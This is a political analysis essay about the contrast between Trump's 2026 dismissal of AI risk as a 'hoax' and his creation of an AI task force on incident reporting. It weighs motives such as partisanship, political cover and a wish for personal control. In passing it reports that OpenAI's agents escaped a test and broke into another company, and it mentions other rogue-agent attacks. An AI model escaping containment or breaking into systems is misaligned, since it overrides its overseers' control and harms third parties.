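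Columnist Ross Douthat asked Trump directly about the risks of AI in an interview that CBS published on 8 November as *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, four days before the task force discussed incident reporting. Trump replied that the risks were not nearly as real as people said, and that they could be managed and already were, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026). He also said he did not mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them. Reuters put these remarks in its headline, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), though a Chinese summary of the story on ifeng added that it was unclear how open he was.

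This position is softer than the one in his posts, because managing AI's risks implies that they are real. But Douthat had asked whether the United States should accept those risks, which is hard to answer without granting that some exist. Trump had also said something similar before. On 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, Duster (2026) reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that Trump was "not against some guardrails". The next day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. On guardrails, then, the 14 September statement is the exception, and by November he had roughly returned to his earlier position.

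The offer to Democrats was newer. RIA Novosti noted that in the autumn Trump and his officials had accused them of playing up AI's dangers to influence the midterms. After the vote he needed their support to pass any law, which probably explains the offer better than a change of heart about AI does.

Trump also told Douthat that someone at a major AI company had been reported to "us" for "doing something bad with AI", that somebody phoned to warn that person about jail, and that the behaviour then changed. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* reports that he did not name the person, the company or the caller, and that nobody has verified the account. The story closely resembles his September boast about stopping AI "people" from doing bad things, since the danger in both is an executive whom the government can frighten.

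Even in Trump's account, the government could step in only because somebody told it what was going on. Emil Michael's reporting system is meant to get that kind of information to the government.

### Did events disprove the claim?

Napiza argues mainly from timing, since Trump dismissed the danger in September and his advisers were dealing with it two months later. The caption under the main photograph in IBTimes UK links the task force's work to the attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company.

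That attack took place in July. OpenAI had admitted to it eight weeks before Trump wrote his posts, so it cannot be what later proved him wrong. If the attack disproves his "hoax" claim, the claim was already disproved when he made it. That would be a more serious charge than the one in the headline, because it would mean Trump ignored evidence he already had.

The argument would be stronger if it used the breach in Australia, the attempts on American agencies' websites and the visa applications, which all became public after 14 September. The visa applications, at least, plainly led the administration to act, since the task force's leaders issued their demand a day after Anthropic's report.

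Events did not visibly change Trump's mind. If they had, he might have dropped the word "hoax" or said that the attacks were more serious than he had realised. In November he was still saying that people exaggerated the risks.

None of these incidents was a takeover, so Trump could accept every detail of them and still say, without contradicting himself, that robots will not march into cities.

### The case that Trump never changed

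Basu wrote on 15 September, the morning after the posts, that Trump had translated a long and complicated argument about AI safety into the "partisan grammar" of his movement, with its hoaxes, conspiracies and traitors. Fear of AI joined a list of supposed hoaxes that already included the Epstein files and the rising cost of living.

Basu also tried to explain why an 80-year-old who avoids email had become so devoted to AI. AI gives Trump a race with China that America is winning, and data centres, chip factories and power plants that he can point to as monuments. Technology executives compete for his attention, and the stock market rises. Then an elite of experts in the safety campaign began telling him no. Trump had been an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, "from the start". But Basu thought he now took the issue more personally, seeing the boom as his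 own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

This account of how Trump talks has held up well. Three weeks later he called people "the enemy" for using the wrong name. Porter reported that when shares fell after the election, amid fears that a Democratic Congress would slow AI down, Trump blamed "Dumocrats" for shrinking people's retirement savings. He had also complained about the word "artificial" before the renaming, at an AI event in Washington in July 2025.

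Trump's policies have favoured fast AI development since he returned to office, but his contempt for warnings about AI is more recent. As a candidate in February 2024, he told Fox Business that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing out there, and his main example was fake videos of himself. That June, on Logan Paul's podcast, he mentioned without mockery people who say AI will take over the human race. In September 2025 he told the United Nations that AI might be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous.

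Basu wrote four days before Trump announced the "AI Force", so he was not explaining the task force. Someone could extend his argument to say that the task force also serves growth. A large attack that a company had hidden would frighten voters and investors, and a president who sees the boom as his own has good reason to want to hear about it early. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because almost any safety measure could be described as protecting the boom.

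This explanation fits least well with actions that burdened an American company, such as the order to suspend Anthropic's model and the October warning that disclosure "is not optional". But both affected Anthropic, whose chief executive Trump already treated as an enemy. The task force's treatment of a company that Trump likes will be a better test of the explanation.

Critics on the left also see continuity, but they disagree about what Trump understands. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) describes a strategy in which the administration treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security so that it can call any slowdown dangerous. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) describes a man who is stuck in a nationalistic myth about a race and has not begun to grasp the risks. Neither account fits the interview with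 Douthat very well, because a president who thinks the risks are small and under control, and who accepts some guardrails, is neither knowingly gambling with human survival nor calling for unrestricted development.

Conservative outlets described the change more favorably. In his WorldNetDaily headline, Joe Kovacs described Trump as shattering "apocalyptic A.I. fears". After the United Nations speech, Clark (2026) stressed national control of the technology in *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'*. Bolt (2026), in *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, presented Clayton's job as safeguarding national AI interests. In this account, the posts and the task force both defend the country, so they don't conflict. But the task force directed its sternest words at American companies, not at foreigners or globalists, which fits this account poorly.

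### Two different risks

Trump may simply have meant what he wrote, and thought a takeover was a fantasy but hacking a serious problem.

The context of the posts supports this. Trump was responding to more than Amodei's warning about a botnet. The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, had just warned that AI could lead to human extinction. That warning was an obvious target for the word "hoax", and it had nothing to do with reporting break-ins.

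But Trump does not seem to have drawn the distinction himself. He could easily have said in the November interview that robots were nonsense and hackers were not. Instead, in the answer that RIA Novosti quoted, he grouped all of AI's risks together and called them overstated. In September, and again in the story about jail, he did distinguish machines from people, but rogue agents fall somewhere between the two.

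His advisers have not kept the two risks apart either, since the study of "model control" that they asked for could cover both.

Even if the distinction is sound, it shows only that the posts and the task force are compatible, not why the task force was created when it was. Rogue agents had been public knowledge since July, and a president who took them seriously all along could have created it then.

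### Officials carrying on with earlier work

Another possibility is that the posts made little difference inside the government. Security officials began working on AI and hacking in June, set up the group for sharing information about software flaws in July, and moved on to incidents in the autumn. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, spoke for the July group and later helped lead the task force's work on the accord.

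On this reading, Trump's remark that the risks "are being managed" would make sense. He may have been happy to let his staff handle the details while he argued about robots.

The explanation that officials quietly got on with the job fits the task force less well, because Trump announced it, chose its leaders and had them report to him and his chief of staff. Most of the people are different too, and the cybersecurity agency has no seat. Reporting by developers was also a new subject that did not follow from the June list.

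In June, the administration was also considering measures beyond cybersecurity. Transformer's weekly AI policy briefing, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, reported that senior officials had discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had floated the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily. So officials were already interested in more control over the companies three months before the posts. But this is poor evidence of concern about safety, because a government that owns part of a company profits when the company grows.

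According to the same issue, Anthropic was already calling for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Amodei then published the second part of his essay on 30 November, after the election. This timing counts against the theory that Democrats or AI companies stirred up the alarm for the midterms, because a scare meant to win votes would probably have started later and stopped sooner.

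### An alternative to regulation

A more cynical reading is that the White House wanted to appear to be doing something. An agreement with no penalties and a task force with no legal powers would let it respond to worried voters without restricting the companies.

Critics of the accord came close to calling it political cover when they doubted that a moral promise would bind anyone. But they were objecting that the accord is weak, which doesn't establish a motive. A weak agreement can also come from haste or from a sincere belief that regulation does harm.

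There is some evidence about motive. Under its charter, the task force must prevent overregulation. If the White House had wanted binding rules, it could have taken up at least one bill, the Obernolte-Trahan AI Act, named after a Republican and a Democrat in the House. A Transformer headline in June called it the best AI bill yet.

On the other hand, Trump had little apparent need for cover, since he has never hidden his dislike of AI regulation. He praised self-policing in front of reporters on the White House driveway. The October demand is also hard to explain as a show for the public, because it committed the task force's leaders to a standard that journalists can now hold them to. If the White House had only wanted to calm people down, it could have thanked Anthropic for its honesty and taken no further action.

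Trump's offer to work with Democrats will test this reading. If they send him a modest bill requiring developers to report break-ins, he will have to sign or veto it, and a veto would be hard to reconcile with the view that he doesn't mind guardrails.

### A president who wants to be the guardrail

Two commentators emphasized the role of Trump's own authority, which the other explanations miss. Una Hajdari noted in Euronews in September that Trump was casting himself as the only safeguard the world needed, while Europe and China were both asking for guardrails. Steven Cash made a similar observation in November in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026), written for The Steady State, a group of former national-security officials. He argued that Trump had picked up the technology industry's habit of describing AI as an emerging intelligence that may surpass people, rather than a tool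 they use. If AI is that powerful, it matters a great deal who governs it, and Cash asked why Trump seemed to think it should be "him, alone".

This idea resolves much of the apparent contradiction between Trump's posts and his task force. In September he rejected controls proposed by executives, Democrats and foreign governments. He then created a body that answers to him. The story about the phone call and the threat of jail fits this explanation better than the others, because it involves no law, regulator or court.

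The accord fits badly with the idea that Trump wanted sole control, because it leaves the checking to the companies' own staff, auditors and directors. A president who wanted sole control would not have praised the companies for policing themselves, and he might have given the task force some real powers or asked Congress for them. Instead, he can make executives nervous, but only if he hears about what their models have done.
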